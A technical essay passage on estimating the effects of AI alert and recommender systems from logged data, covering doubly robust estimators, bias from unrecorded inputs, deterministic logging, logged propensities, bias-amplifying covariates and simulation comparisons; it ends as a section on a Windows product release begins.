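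They applied the estimator to 1,161 leukaemia patients in Beijing who had one of two kinds of stem-cell transplant. In the half of the data held back for testing, the largest difference between the two transplant groups on any of six covariates was 0.639 standard deviations before weighting, 0.077 after weighting with ordinary propensity scores and below 0.001 with balanced ones. The usual doubly robust method's best rule had an estimated average time to relapse of 1,588 days, and the new method's had 1,626, but the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. The analysis balanced only the averages of the six covariates, so near-perfect balance does not show whether relapse also depends on their squares or combinations.

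## What an unrecorded input does to the guarantee

Double robustness relies on unconfoundedness at one step of the algebra, which treats alerted patients with covariates X as representative of all patients with those covariates. If the AI also used an input U that the log does not record, alerted patients can differ in U from unalerted patients with the same X, and the step fails.

### The error that neither model touches

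Suppose X and U together account for the recommendation, so that alerts are random among patients who share both. Let π(X, U) be the true probability of an alert, and let μ1(X, U) and μ0(X, U) be the expected outcomes with and without one. The propensity score e(X) is then the average of π over patients with covariates X. If a nurse opened a chart for an unrecorded reason, that reason would enter the algebra in the same way as a missing input.

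An outcome model can learn only from outcomes in the log. With unlimited data, the best it can do for alerted patients is r1(X) = E[Y | A = 1, X], their actual average outcome. The target is m1(X) = E[μ1 | X], the average if everyone with those covariates had an alert. Repeating the earlier derivation with r1 as the alerted patients' average gives an error of

m̂ + (e/ê)(r1 − m̂) − m1 = (e − ê)(r1 − m̂)/ê + (r1 − m1)

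The first term on the right is the product of the modelling errors, which is zero if either model fits the log correctly. The second term is the confounding, and better models cannot reduce it because it contains neither ê nor m̂.

Its size depends on who ends up with an alert. Among patients with the same X, those with a particular U appear in the alerted group in proportion to π, so r1 = E[πμ1 | X]/e. Since e = E[π | X],

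r1 − m1 = { E[πμ1 | X] − E[π | X]·E[μ1 | X] } / e = Cov(π, μ1 | X)/e

Patients appear in the unalerted group in proportion to 1 − π, so the same steps give an error of −Cov(π, μ0 | X)/(1 − e) in the no-alert mean. Subtracting one from the other and averaging over patients gives the confounding bias of the estimated effect:

E[ Cov(π, μ1 | X)/e + Cov(π, μ0 | X)/(1 − e) ]

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high for the same patients. An alert system that works as intended assigns higher alert probabilities to patients at higher risk of death. If it does so partly through an unrecorded input, both covariances are positive, and the alert looks more harmful or less helpful than it is. For the value of a deployed rule, only the second term matters, because the analyst estimates only the no-alert mean.

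Genbäck and de Luna (2017), in *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding*, derive a similar split under a different model of the missing factors. The doubly robust estimator has only a confounding bias, while outcome regression also has a misspecification bias. Genbäck and de Luna measure confounding by the correlation between the parts of the treatment and of the outcome that the recorded covariates do not explain. If missing factors account for a tenth of the unexplained variation in each, that correlation is 0.1.

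In the simulations, the outcome models were badly misspecified and the propensity model was correct. In outcome regression, the biases from misspecification and confounding were about equal at a correlation of 0.05, and the confounding bias was larger from 0.1 upwards. In one design the two biases had opposite signs, so outcome regression alone came closer to the truth than the doubly robust estimator, which had removed the misspecification bias that was offsetting the confounding.

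*A unified framework for estimating direct causal effect under spatial confounding* (2026) uses the term "partial double robustness" for the property that remains when a confounder is unmeasured. The residual bias disappears only if the treatment does not depend on that confounder, and the worst-case bias is larger when overlap is poor. Poor overlap has the same effect in the formula above, because it brings one of the denominators, e or 1 − e, close to zero.

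### The hospital without the note

Now delete the nurse's note from the log of the invented hospital, where the danger sign raised the probability of an alert from 0.2 to 0.8:

| | Visits | Deaths | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 500 | 105 | 0.21 |
| No alert | 500 | 70 | 0.14 |

The danger sign puts a patient's alert probability 0.3 above the average of 0.5 and the risk of death 0.1 above average. Its absence puts both below average by the same amounts. Each covariance is therefore 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the bias is 0.03/0.5 + 0.03/0.5 = 0.12. The estimate is then +0.07, although the true effect is −0.05.

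Suppose the log still holds each patient's age, and age is unrelated to both the sign and the alert. The alerted and unalerted groups then have the same age distribution before any weighting, and a covariate-balancing method will show perfect balance on everything recorded, but the estimate will still be +0.07.

*Rescuing double robustness* (2025) uses the term "double fragility" for what happens when both models are wrong and their errors multiply. An analyst who has the note can avoid this by adding it to either model. Without the note, both models are wrong about the potential outcomes even though they match the log exactly. In the log, half of the patients had an alert, and 21% of those patients died. A more flexible model will produce the same numbers, and a specification test will not reject either model.

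No other method can do better with this log alone. A second hospital could have no patients with the danger sign, an AI that shows alerts by coin toss, and alerts that each raise the risk of death from 0.14 to 0.21. Its log would be identical to the first hospital's, even though its alerts cause deaths. Any calculation that uses only the log must give the same answer for both hospitals. Taufiq calls this problem causal unidentifiability, and it remains even with infinite data.

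More data makes the estimate more misleading. With 1,000 visits, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.12, which already excludes both zero and the true value. With 100,000 visits, it runs from about 0.065 to 0.075.

### Checks that pass anyway

Companies that log recommendations have standard checks on their propensities. One compares how often each action occurred with how often the propensities imply it should have. Another computes the average importance weight, which should be 1. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that both checks pass when an analyst estimates the propensities from a log that lacks the system's inputs. The estimated propensities are the observed frequencies, so the first comparison cannot fail, and the weights average 1 whatever effect the missing inputs had. In the hospital, the 500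 alerted patients have a weight of 2 each, so their weights add up to 1,000, the total number of patients.

In their simulation, a system recommends one of two items. One gives every user an average reward of 0.7. The other, a niche item, gives its fans a reward of 1 and everyone else 0. The system knows who the fans are and usually shows each user the better item, but the log does not record who they are. The niche item looks better than it is because the system shows it mostly to fans. If half of the users are fans and the system picks the worse item 10% of the time, the confounded estimate for the niche item is 0.9, while showing it to everyone would earn 0.5. With two million simulated records, weighting by the estimated propensities led to choosing the niche item unless the logging system's choices were close to random. Weighting by the true propensities did not have this bias.

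### When the AI leaves nothing to chance

The AI in the invented hospital has so far acted partly at random. Most deployed alerts follow a fixed rule, so suppose instead that every patient with the danger sign gets an alert and nobody else does:

| Patients | Visits | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, alert | 500 | 125 |
| No sign, no alert | 500 | 50 |

If the log includes the note, the propensity score is 1 for patients with the sign and 0 for the rest. No alerted patient has an unalerted counterpart, and calculating the weights requires dividing by zero. The analyst therefore learns that they can't answer the question from the log.

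If the log lacks the note, every patient has a propensity score of 0.5, no weight exceeds 2, and overlap looks perfect. The estimate is precise but badly wrong, at 0.25 − 0.10 = +0.15 when the true effect is −0.05. If the log included the note, the lack of overlap would be visible.

The same thing happens in any log of a deterministic AI. If the rule is fixed and nothing else intervenes, π is 0 or 1 for every patient. A propensity score strictly between 0 and 1 can then arise only because patients with the same X had different values of U. All of the apparent overlap comes from the missing input. The bias also takes a simpler form:

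E[ (1 − e)·D1 + e·D0 ]

Here D1 is the difference in μ1 between flagged and unflagged patients with the same recorded covariates, and D0 is the same difference in μ0. In the example, both differences and the bias are 0.20. The differences measure how well the AI separates high-risk from low-risk patients using information missing from the log, so the estimate of the AI's effect gets worse as the missing input improves the AI's predictions.

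When the AI is deterministic, analysts who see a plot of well-spread propensity scores should find out why patients who look similar in the data got different recommendations, though they usually take such a plot as good news.

*A Gaussian process framework for overlap and causal effect estimation* (2018) had already identified clinical decision support and deterministic treatment rules as threats to overlap. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) studies logs in which some actions had no chance of being taken. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) distinguishes this problem from fully deterministic logging, which is harder because the log contains no randomness. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) states that all existing estimators "fail drastically" in that case.

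Both 2026 papers get their variation from other sources. The first combines logs from several domains, such as different hospitals, and the second uses the randomness of users' clicks. A hospital might use data from another hospital that followed a different rule, provided that similar patients would have had similar outcomes at both.

Adding covariates to the log does not remove the difficulty. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, point out that more covariates make unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap harder to satisfy. If the AI is deterministic, a log with every input has no overlap, so any overlap means that the log lacks an input that affected the recommendation.

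### When a missing input does no harm

The bias formula also shows when a missing input is harmless. Each covariance is zero if either of its two quantities does not vary with U once X is fixed.

The first possibility is that U does not predict the outcome given X. Suppose an AI's score depends slightly on which of two identical machines measured a patient's blood pressure, and patients reach the machines by chance. The machine then works like a lottery and creates genuine overlap even with a deterministic rule, and the analyst does not need to know that the machine mattered. But developers train these systems to predict outcomes, so an input that moves the score probably carries information about risk, unless the model has learned noise or the recorded covariates contain the same information.

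The second possibility is that U does not move the recommendation given X. Deaths may depend heavily on a fact that the AI received, but if that fact never changed which patients had alerts, it is balanced between the groups on average. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show how easily this protection disappears in ordinary engineering work. Their example, from the advertising company Criteo, is a team that trains its system each day on the previous day's log:

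- At first the system personalises recommendations using one feature, and the team safely ignores a second.
- The team adds the second feature, and clicks go up.
- The team decides that the feature is not worth its engineering cost, removes it and retrains on the log from the day when the system used it.

The retraining procedure is the same one that worked before, but now the ignored feature has influenced the logged recommendations. In a simulation with 400,000 samples, the click rate dropped for a day, then recovered because the next day's log came from a system without the feature. In an A/B test where only one version used the feature and both trained on a combined log, the harm to the version without it lasted as long as the test ran. Training each version on its own log fixed this but gave each a smaller sample.

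Merkov and colleagues could have adjusted for the feature because it was in the log. A hospital that changes its model may not be able to do this. An analyst who pools logs across versions has to find out which inputs each version used.

A recorded proxy for the missing input can still leave much of the bias. Suppose the hospital log lacks the note but holds a triage code that matches the danger sign in 90% of patients, and that the AI does not use the code. Among patients with the same code, the covariance is only 0.0108, about a third of what it was. But the propensity scores are now 0.74 and 0.26, so the bias is 0.0108/0.74 + 0.0108/0.26 = 0.056. The proxy has removed only about half of the bias, and the estimate is +0.006, which makes a real benefit look like no effect.

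### Why a logged probability can replace the missing input

The estimate also survives if the system wrote down the true probability of each recommendation when it acted. Let p be this logged propensity, equal to π(X, U), and let the outcome model m̂ use only the recorded covariates and come from other cases. For patients with the same X and U, the average of A·(Y − m̂) is

E[ A·(Y − m̂) | X, U ] = π·(μ1 − m̂)

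This holds because an alerted patient's outcome is Y(1) and, among patients with the same X and U, chance alone decides who has an alert. Dividing by p, which equals π, leaves μ1 − m̂. Adding the outcome model's prediction m̂ gives μ1, whose average over all patients is E[Y(1)]. The outcome model cancels out however wrong it is, and the calculation never uses the value of U. The same argument applies to the no-alert mean, with 1 − p in place of p, so the estimate of the effect is unbiased as long as p is never 0 or 1.

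Return to the hospital where the AI acts partly at random, and suppose that the log lacks the note but has a field containing 0.8 or 0.2. The outcome model still predicts a risk of 0.14 for every unalerted patient:

| Logged alert probability | Unalerted patients | Deaths | Predicted deaths | Weight 1/(1 − p) | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 30 | 14 | 5 | +80 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 | 56 | 1.25 | −20 |

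The net correction of 60 deaths per 1,000 visits raises the no-alert mean from 0.14 to its true value, 0.20. The corresponding correction lowers the alert mean from 0.21 to 0.15, so the estimated effect is −0.05. The analyst can make these corrections without knowing that the field reflects a nurse's note.

The logged probability has to account for everything that determines whether the recommendation appears. For an alert like COMPOSER's, if the probability accounted only for the software, any confounding from the nurse's choice to open the chart would remain.

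Many systems log a risk score instead of a probability. If the alert depends on the patient only through the score, all patients with the same score have the same π, so the covariances among them are zero. Adjusting for the score therefore removes the confounding of the recommendation, even if the score was computed from thousands of unrecorded inputs.

But a logged score does not create overlap if the threshold is fixed. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) uses cases close to the boundary between two actions, so it estimates an effect only for those cases. If the hospital instead withheld a random fifth of the alerts above the threshold, p would be 0.8 for those patients and 0 for the rest. That would be enough to estimate the value of the deployed rule, which only requires p to be below 1.

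### Known probabilities in a complete log

Logged propensities are valuable even if the log holds every input. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021) argue in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* that estimation can fail even when all confounders are measured. If a covariate such as lactate is continuous, no two patients share exactly the same value, so an analyst has to compare patients with similar values. That works if risk and alert probability change smoothly with the covariate. Aronow and colleagues use a 1997 result by Robins and Ritov to show that, without some such assumption, no estimator is uniformly consistent. This means that for any method and any sample size, there is some population in which the method's estimate is still far from the truth.

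If the propensities are known, simple weighting is unbiased at every sample size, and its error shrinks as 1/√n no matter how complicated the assignment rule is. An outcome model fitted on other cases can reduce the error further. Known propensities also give a confidence interval that is valid in finite samples, though it is wide. For 100,000 cases with propensities between 0.1 and 0.9, the 95% interval for the average of an outcome that ranges from 0 to 1 is about ±0.043.

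Aronow and colleagues simulated a treatment that had no effect, with one recorded covariate between 0 and 1. The covariate confounded the treatment and the outcome because both had the same probability, which depended on its value. That probability followed a smooth logistic curve in the first design and a wave in the second. In the third, it jumped between 0.1 and 0.9 across narrow bins, with 100 times as many bins as cases. They repeated each simulation 500 times.

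In the third design, a recorded input can be as useless as a missing one, because there are so many bins that hardly any holds two cases, and a model cannot learn the pattern. By the bias formula, an analyst who ignored the covariate would estimate an effect of 0.16/0.5 + 0.16/0.5 = +0.64 when the true effect is zero. Weighting by the true propensities had a typical error (root mean square) of 0.028 with 1,000 cases, 0.0085 with 10,000 and 0.0027 with 100,000.

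The methods with known propensities had lower errors in the smooth designs too. Doubly robust estimators built on random forests did poorly there, and their errors in the first design were so large that Aronow and colleagues left them off the plot. They attribute some of the gap to the unfavorable design and their choice of algorithm, so the simulations do not show how large it would be in a typical hospital. Outcome models had mixed results. In the third design with 1,000 cases, one random-forest adjustment had an error of 0.056, twice that of plain weighting, although the estimate remained unbiased.

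An alert rule is unlikely to alternate between thousands of bins, but Aronow and colleagues argue that algorithmic systems often have many inputs and assign very different probabilities to slightly different cases, conditions under which estimated propensities do badly. They add that the analyst needs only the probability for each case in the sample, not the whole assignment function.

### Covariates that make the bias worse

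Without logged propensities, it is natural to balance every covariate in the log and hope to reduce whatever confounding remains. Some covariates increase it.

Suppose the invented hospital has two wards of equal size. One uses a sensitive alert setting and the other a strict one. The ward has no effect on the risk of death, and the danger sign is equally common in both. The note, again missing from the log, now moves the alert probability less than before:

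| | Sign | No sign | Propensity score within the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive ward | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Strict ward | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If the analyst ignores the ward, the covariance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, the propensity score is 0.5, and the bias is 0.04. The estimate is −0.01, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. If the analyst adjusts for the ward, the covariance stays at 0.01 but the denominators become 0.85 and 0.15. The bias nearly doubles to 0.078, and the estimate becomes +0.028, which has the wrong sign.

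Ward settings cause much of the variation in who has an alert, and that variation is harmless because it is unrelated to risk. Comparing patients within wards discards this harmless variation. In the ward with the sensitive setting, almost every patient has an alert, so the few without one mostly lack the danger sign.

Pearl (2012), in *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates*, gives the general result for linear models, which he credits to earlier work by Bhattacharya and Vogt and by Wooldridge. Let all variables have a variance of 1. A covariate Z affects the treatment with strength c3 and has no other link to the outcome, while an unmeasured confounder affects the treatment with strength c1 and the outcome with strength c2. The bias without adjustment is c1c2. Adjusting for Z changes it to

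c1c2 / (1 − c3²)

The correlation between ward and alert in the example is 0.7, so the factor is 1/(1 − 0.49) = 1.96, which matches the increase from 0.04 to 0.078. The method of adjustment makes no difference in large samples. Matching, regression and weighting all amplify the bias.

A covariate that also affects the outcome is a confounder, so adjusting for it removes the bias it causes but amplifies the rest. If its effect on the outcome is c4 and all the effects are positive, Pearl shows that adjustment reduces the overall bias when c4/c3 is at least c1c2/(1 − c3²). This condition is hard to satisfy when c3 is close to 1, so the best predictors of the treatment are the most dangerous ones to adjust for. *Causal Simulation Experiments* (2020) similarly warns against choosing variables for their strong association with treatment when their association with the outcome is weak. A lasso that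 selects covariates because they predict alerts chooses variables in this way.

Pearl also found exceptions in non-linear models, where adjusting for such a variable can reduce the bias or create bias where there was none. Ding, VanderWeele and Robins (2017), in *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding*, prove that amplification occurs in a broad class of non-linear models. For example, it occurs if the covariate and the confounder both raise the probability of treatment, their effects on that probability add or multiply, and the confounder raises the outcome. They also drew a million random sets of probabilities for the case where all variables are binary, and adjustment increased the bias in about 68% of them.

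That percentage does not measure how often amplification happens in practice, because the probabilities in real studies are not drawn at random. The effect can also be small. Adjustment raised the bias in one of Ding and colleagues' numerical examples from 0.0024 to 0.0034, and lowered the bias in another from 0.0023 to 0.0022. In a real dataset on education and fertility, the estimates were 1.76 with adjustment and 1.77 without it.

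They suggest analysing the data both with and without a doubtful covariate. If the results agree, amplification by that covariate is not a concern, though other confounding may remain. For alert logs, the doubtful covariates are operational ones such as ward settings, software versions and shift times. Laboratory results and diagnoses usually predict the outcome, so leaving them out would probably do more harm than including them.

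### When the analyst has data that the model lacks

A similar problem arises when the log is complete but the deployed model can use only part of it. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, call this runtime confounding. Their example is a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers hear allegations and decide which to investigate. The risk tool cannot process the calls in real time, so it uses only administrative records. The agency records the calls, so an analyst can study them later.

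Developers often build such a tool by discarding the inputs it will not have and training it on past cases that received the decision of interest. This gives the same covariance bias as a missing log entry. If workers investigated the most worrying calls, the cases they screened out were safer than their administrative records suggested, and a model trained on those cases underestimates the risk of not investigating.

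Coston and colleagues avoid this by using all the data during training. They fit the propensity and outcome models with the allegations included, calculate the AIPW term for each case, and then train a simpler model to predict that term from the administrative records alone. The final model runs without the allegations, but the values it was trained to predict were already corrected using them.

They tested the method on more than 30,000 calls, treating race and the allegations as the confounders the tool could not use. The mean squared error was 0.290 for the common approach and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. A two-stage method without propensities did almost as well, at 0.249, so most of the gain came from including the missing confounders. To evaluate the methods, they assumed that race, the allegations and the administrative records captured all the confounding.

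When an input is unrecorded, the AI has information that the analyst lacks, so this correction is unavailable. Predicting the missing input from the recorded covariates does not help either because, as Coston and colleagues point out, such a prediction is only a function of data the model already has. Coston (2021) later writes in *Counterfactual predictions under runtime confounding* that progress is generally impossible if nothing is known about the unmeasured confounders.

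A hospital might still recover the input for some cases, for example by retrieving archived notes from a few months of visits. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues, 2026) extends Coston and colleagues' approach to two populations, one with all the confounders recorded and one with only some of them, and constructs prediction intervals for individual outcomes in the second. The method requires that patients with the same values of the covariates recorded in both populations have the same distribution of potential outcomes in each. That is plausible if the notes survive for one period because of a change in storage, but much less so if staff archived only the notes of patients who did badly.

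## What simulations show about balanced and doubly robust estimates

The error formulas so far describe how estimates behave in large logs. Statisticians use simulations to study how much error two slightly wrong models cause in a log of, say, 1,000 cases, and which way of choosing weights works best with such models. They invent a population with a known true effect, draw thousands of datasets from it, and compare each estimator's results with that effect.

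### Two slightly wrong models

A simulation from 2007 did the most to damage the reputation of doubly robust estimators. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, estimated the average of an outcome that was missing for half the people in each dataset. This is the same problem as estimating the average outcome with an alert when only half the patients had one. Each person has four independent, normally distributed traits, and the outcome is

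y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7(z₂ + z₃ + z₄) + noise

The log-odds that the outcome y is present are −z₁ + 0.5z₂ − 0.25z₃ − 0.1z₄. The true average of y is 210, but the average among people whose y is present is 200.

The analyst sees four distorted versions of the traits, such as exp(z₁/2), instead of the traits themselves. Someone who knew the distortions could reverse them, so no confounder is hidden and unconfoundedness holds. But an analyst would have no reason to guess the right formulas, and the ordinary linear and logistic models look trustworthy. In one sample of 200, the wrong outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and its residuals showed no obvious problem. Each wrong model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

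Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 datasets of 1,000 people each:

| Estimator | Root mean square error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression, wrong model | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting, wrong model | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| AIPW, only the outcome model wrong | 1.75 | 1.02 |
| AIPW, only the propensity model wrong | 1.49 | 0.80 |
| AIPW, both models wrong | 157.21 | 5.32 |

AIPW performed as expected when either model was right. When both were wrong, its root mean square error was about 90 times that of the regression it was supposed to improve. A few very large weights caused most of this error, but even the median error was more than four times the regression's. More data also increased the root mean square error, which had been 13 with 200 people per dataset.

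Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, replied that nobody should expect these estimators to do well in the example. Robins had warned in 2000 that simple predictions may be preferable when the weights vary widely. When Robins and colleagues repeated the simulation, one dataset included a person whose outcome was observed despite an estimated propensity below 1/17,000. If the outcome had been yes or no, that person alone could have raised a purely weighted estimate of a proportion above 17. They therefore recommended doubly robust estimators that cannot leave the range of possible values, even if this introduced some bias.

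Robins and colleagues also reversed the data, keeping the outcomes that had been missing and deleting the others. Every doubly robust estimator in Kang and Schafer's comparison then had lower bias and mean squared error than regression. Regression had done better the first time because its straight line happened to extrapolate well in one direction. An analyst who wants an alert's average effect on all patients has to extrapolate in both directions. When the weights vary this much, the analyst usually can't tell from the data which estimator to trust. Robins and colleagues advise either giving no estimate or reporting how it changes across several models.

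### Constraining the weights

Both sides agreed that the weights were a large part of the problem, and balancing constrains them directly. Weights that match a group to the whole sample have to add up to the number of people in the sample, so nobody in a dataset of 1,000 could have a weight of 17,000.

Zhang and colleagues cite Kang and Schafer's result when they argue for building balance into AIPW. In their own simulation, both working models omit non-linear terms. The true average outcome under the rule they evaluate, calculated from their formulas, is about 33. The table gives results for 500 datasets of 1,000 people. Its last column combines the bias with the random spread:

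| Propensity scores | Outcome model | Bias | Spread (standard deviation) | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Least squares | 3.20 | 4.59 | 5.60 |
| Ordinary | Chosen to minimise variance | 0.99 | 4.12 | 4.24 |
| Balanced | Least squares | 1.48 | 4.03 | 4.30 |
| Balanced | Chosen to minimise variance | −0.39 | 4.26 | 4.28 |

Balancing cut the bias of the usual estimator by more than half, and the variance-minimising outcome model removed most of the rest. The second reduction was partly luck, because minimising variance happened to reduce bias in this design. The last three methods have almost the same overall error, since most of the error at this sample size is random variation. Lower bias matters more in larger datasets. When Zhang and colleagues used the estimates to choose treatment rules with both models wrong, their method did best with samples of 2,000 people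 or more, but not with 500.

Sondhi and colleagues tested their classifier-based weights on real datasets that they turned into off-policy problems. They trained a model to predict a number, such as the quality of a wine, and treated its predictions as the actions of a new rule. An action earned more the closer it came to the true number. The logged actions were random draws from the numbers in the training data. Over 300 repetitions per dataset, the root mean square errors were:

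| Dataset | Outcome model alone | Ordinary weights alone | Ordinary weights and outcome model | Balanced weights alone | Balanced weights and outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 0.693 | 0.128 | 1.517 | 0.030 | 0.266 |
| Auto | 0.406 | 0.324 | 1.272 | 0.071 | 0.181 |
| Housing | 0.542 | 1.367 | 3.668 | 0.130 | 0.445 |
| Power | 0.109 | 0.060 | 0.138 | 0.040 | 0.066 |
| Wine | 0.488 | 0.825 | 3.737 | 0.205 | 0.191 |

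With ordinary weights, the doubly robust estimate was worse than either the outcome model or the weights alone in all five datasets. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can happen when inaccurate or highly variable weights compound the errors of a poor outcome model. With balanced weights, the doubly robust estimate did better than the outcome model in all five datasets, but balanced weights alone did better still in four of them.

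These gaps are probably larger than they would be for an alert. The actions here are continuous, so ordinary weighting has to estimate a probability density for each case, while an alert has only two values. In Sondhi and colleagues' experiments with a handful of possible actions, balanced weights usually still had lower overall error, with slightly more bias. Because the logged actions were random, there was no confounding to remove, so the experiments test only whether the weights are stable.

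### Six weighting methods on simulated patients

Peyrot and colleagues compared six methods on data designed to resemble medical records, with ten covariates, six of them yes-or-no. A quarter of the patients had the outcome event, and in the main simulation the treatment had no effect. The scenarios varied in three ways:

- The datasets had 250, 500, 1,000 or 2,000 patients.
- The treated share was 25%, 50% or 75%.
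- Confounding was weak, moderate or strong, so that a plain comparison of the two groups was wrong by 5, 10 or 15 percentage points.

Stronger confounding also meant poorer overlap. With half the patients treated, 99.5% of patients had propensity scores between 5% and 95% under weak confounding, compared with 75% under strong confounding. Peyrot and colleagues drew 5,000 datasets for each of the 36 combinations.

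Four of the methods use propensity scores: ordinary logistic regression, the just-identified and over-identified versions of Imai and Ratkovic's method, and Zhao's tailored loss. The other two choose weights without a propensity model. Energy balancing makes the groups' whole covariate distributions as similar as possible, and kernel optimal matching minimises the largest error that any outcome function in a broad class could cause. Peyrot and colleagues used each set of weights both in a plain weighted comparison and in a doubly robust estimate with a logistic outcome model.

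The choice of method hardly mattered when confounding was weak. As confounding grew, energy balancing and kernel optimal matching had the lowest errors in the plain comparison, generally followed by the just-identified method, the over-identified method, and ordinary weighting.

The tailored-loss method had a different problem. Its error stopped shrinking as the datasets grew, levelling off at about 5 percentage points under moderate confounding and 8 under strong confounding. Most of this error was bias, at about 4 and 8 points, so the method had removed only about 60% of the moderate confounding and less than half of the strong. Its estimates also varied little between datasets, which made its confidence intervals narrow. The 95% intervals contained the true value about 25% of the time under moderate confounding and almost never under strong confounding.

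Peyrot and colleagues suspect that their tuning was the problem, although they followed published advice where it existed. The tailored-loss method's penalty tolerates some imbalance, which an outcome model can correct. In the doubly robust estimates, bias approached zero for all six methods as the datasets grew, and the tailored-loss method was among the more accurate. Ordinary weighting was still the most sensitive to strong confounding, followed by the just-identified method.

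Confidence intervals were less reliable than the estimates. Most of the doubly robust intervals were too narrow in small datasets and approached 95% coverage in larger ones. In the plain comparison, the variances estimated for energy balancing and kernel optimal matching were often 1.5 times the true variance under moderate confounding and 1.8 times under strong confounding, which makes an interval 22% to 34% too wide.

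The value of a deployed rule depends on its effect on treated patients. Estimates of this effect generally had larger errors than estimates of the effect on everyone, but those errors were smallest when few patients were treated, as is usual with alerts. When a quarter of patients were treated, the doubly robust intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time.

Peyrot and colleagues also analysed a simulated cohort of 17,044 mothers and infants, which other researchers had calibrated to a real trial. Joining a breastfeeding programme raised infants' weight at three months by 165 grams on average. All six doubly robust estimates were 164 or 165 grams. Without an outcome model, five of the six estimates ranged from 158 to 167 grams, but the tailored-loss estimate was 188 grams, with an interval of 170 to 207.

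The outcome was easier to model here than in Kang and Schafer's example. The fitted models omitted some non-linear terms but included every confounder, and the treatment had the same effect on every patient.

### Hiding a confounder

Kang and Schafer's design can also show the bias from a missing input. Suppose the analyst has no data on z₁, in any form, but has perfect data and correct models for the other three traits. The covariance formula implies that the doubly robust estimate then converges to about 199, which is about 11 below the true value of 210. The raw average of 200 is slightly closer, because adjusting for z₂ removes a bias that partly offset the one from z₁. By comparison, using the wrong formulas biased outcome regression by only 0.8.

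Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, varied the strength of a hidden confounder. Their simulated population has one recorded covariate, X, spread evenly from −2 to 2, and a hidden factor, U, that half of the people have. Lower outcomes are better. U lowers the outcome and makes treatment more likely, so the treatment looks better than it is. At a confounding strength of 2, having U doubles the odds of treatment relative to a baseline, and not having it halves them. A person with X = 0 then has a 0.77 probability of treatment with U and 0.45 without it.

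Hess and colleagues report how well the learned treatment rules performed, but not the bias of any effect estimate. Their published formulas give the bias when combined with the covariance formula. The treatment raises the average outcome by 2, so it is harmful on average, but with unlimited data a doubly robust estimate would be:

| Confounding strength | Doubly robust estimate of the effect | Improvement from the learned rule |
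|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.70 | 1.30 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| 16 | −1.32 | 0.04 |

At a strength of 4, a harmful treatment already looks beneficial. The last column comes from Hess and colleagues' experiments and gives the drop in the average outcome compared with assigning treatment at random. By their formulas, the best possible rule based on X would achieve about 1.42.

At a strength of 2, the learned rule achieved over 90% of the possible improvement even though the effect estimate was off by 1.3. The rule depends only on the sign of the estimated effect for each kind of patient, so the same log can yield a good rule and a badly wrong estimate of what the AI achieves.

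At a strength of 16, the improvement almost disappeared. Confounding does not explain all of this loss, because with unlimited data the same formulas give an improvement of about 0.75. The rest of the loss presumably comes from training neural networks on limited data. Weighting without an outcome model gave similar improvements of 1.31, 0.60 and 0.03, so adding the outcome model provided little protection.

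Hess and colleagues also created a hidden confounder in real data from the International Stroke Trial, which had randomly assigned patients to aspirin, heparin, both or neither. From the training data, they dropped 60% of the untreated patients with above-average diastolic blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure. They then deleted the blood pressure column. The standard methods, including the doubly robust one, generally learned poor treatment rules from the remaining data. Hess and colleagues' own method, which guards against hidden confounding of a stated strength, did best.

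However, it did best when they set that strength to 24. If the trial's four groups were equal in size, dropping those patients corresponds to a strength of at most about 3. The setting that produces the best rule is therefore a poor guide to how much confounding the data contain.

### The number that researchers have to choose

In these simulations, the researchers chose the strength of the hidden confounder. An analyst with a hospital's alert log could simulate strengths of 2, 4 and 16 and get three different answers, but would not know which applied to the hospital. Making the simulated patients more realistic does not solve this, because calibration can reproduce the ages, diagnoses, alert rates and death rates in the log but not the relationship between an unrecorded input and the outcome. An analyst can measure the confounding only with data from outside the log, such as archived notes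 or a period of randomly assigned alerts.

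## Tests against randomised experiments

When an organisation has randomised an intervention for some people and let others choose whether to use it, an analyst can estimate the effect from the second group's logs, using only the recorded covariates, and compare the result with the experiment's. If the gap is larger than chance would explain, either the log lacks something important or the models fit badly.

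The comparison is fair only if the two groups of people are alike and both estimates measure the same average effect on the same outcome. The experiment also has sampling error, so it cannot reveal a small bias.

### A Windows feature that users could choose

Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft released with and without randomisation at the same time. The feature is ordinary software, not AI advice, and the published data conceal what it does. Device owners decided whether to turn it on, whereas software selects the patients who get an alert. But both settings have the same statistical problem: treated and untreated cases differ, and the log records only some of the reasons.

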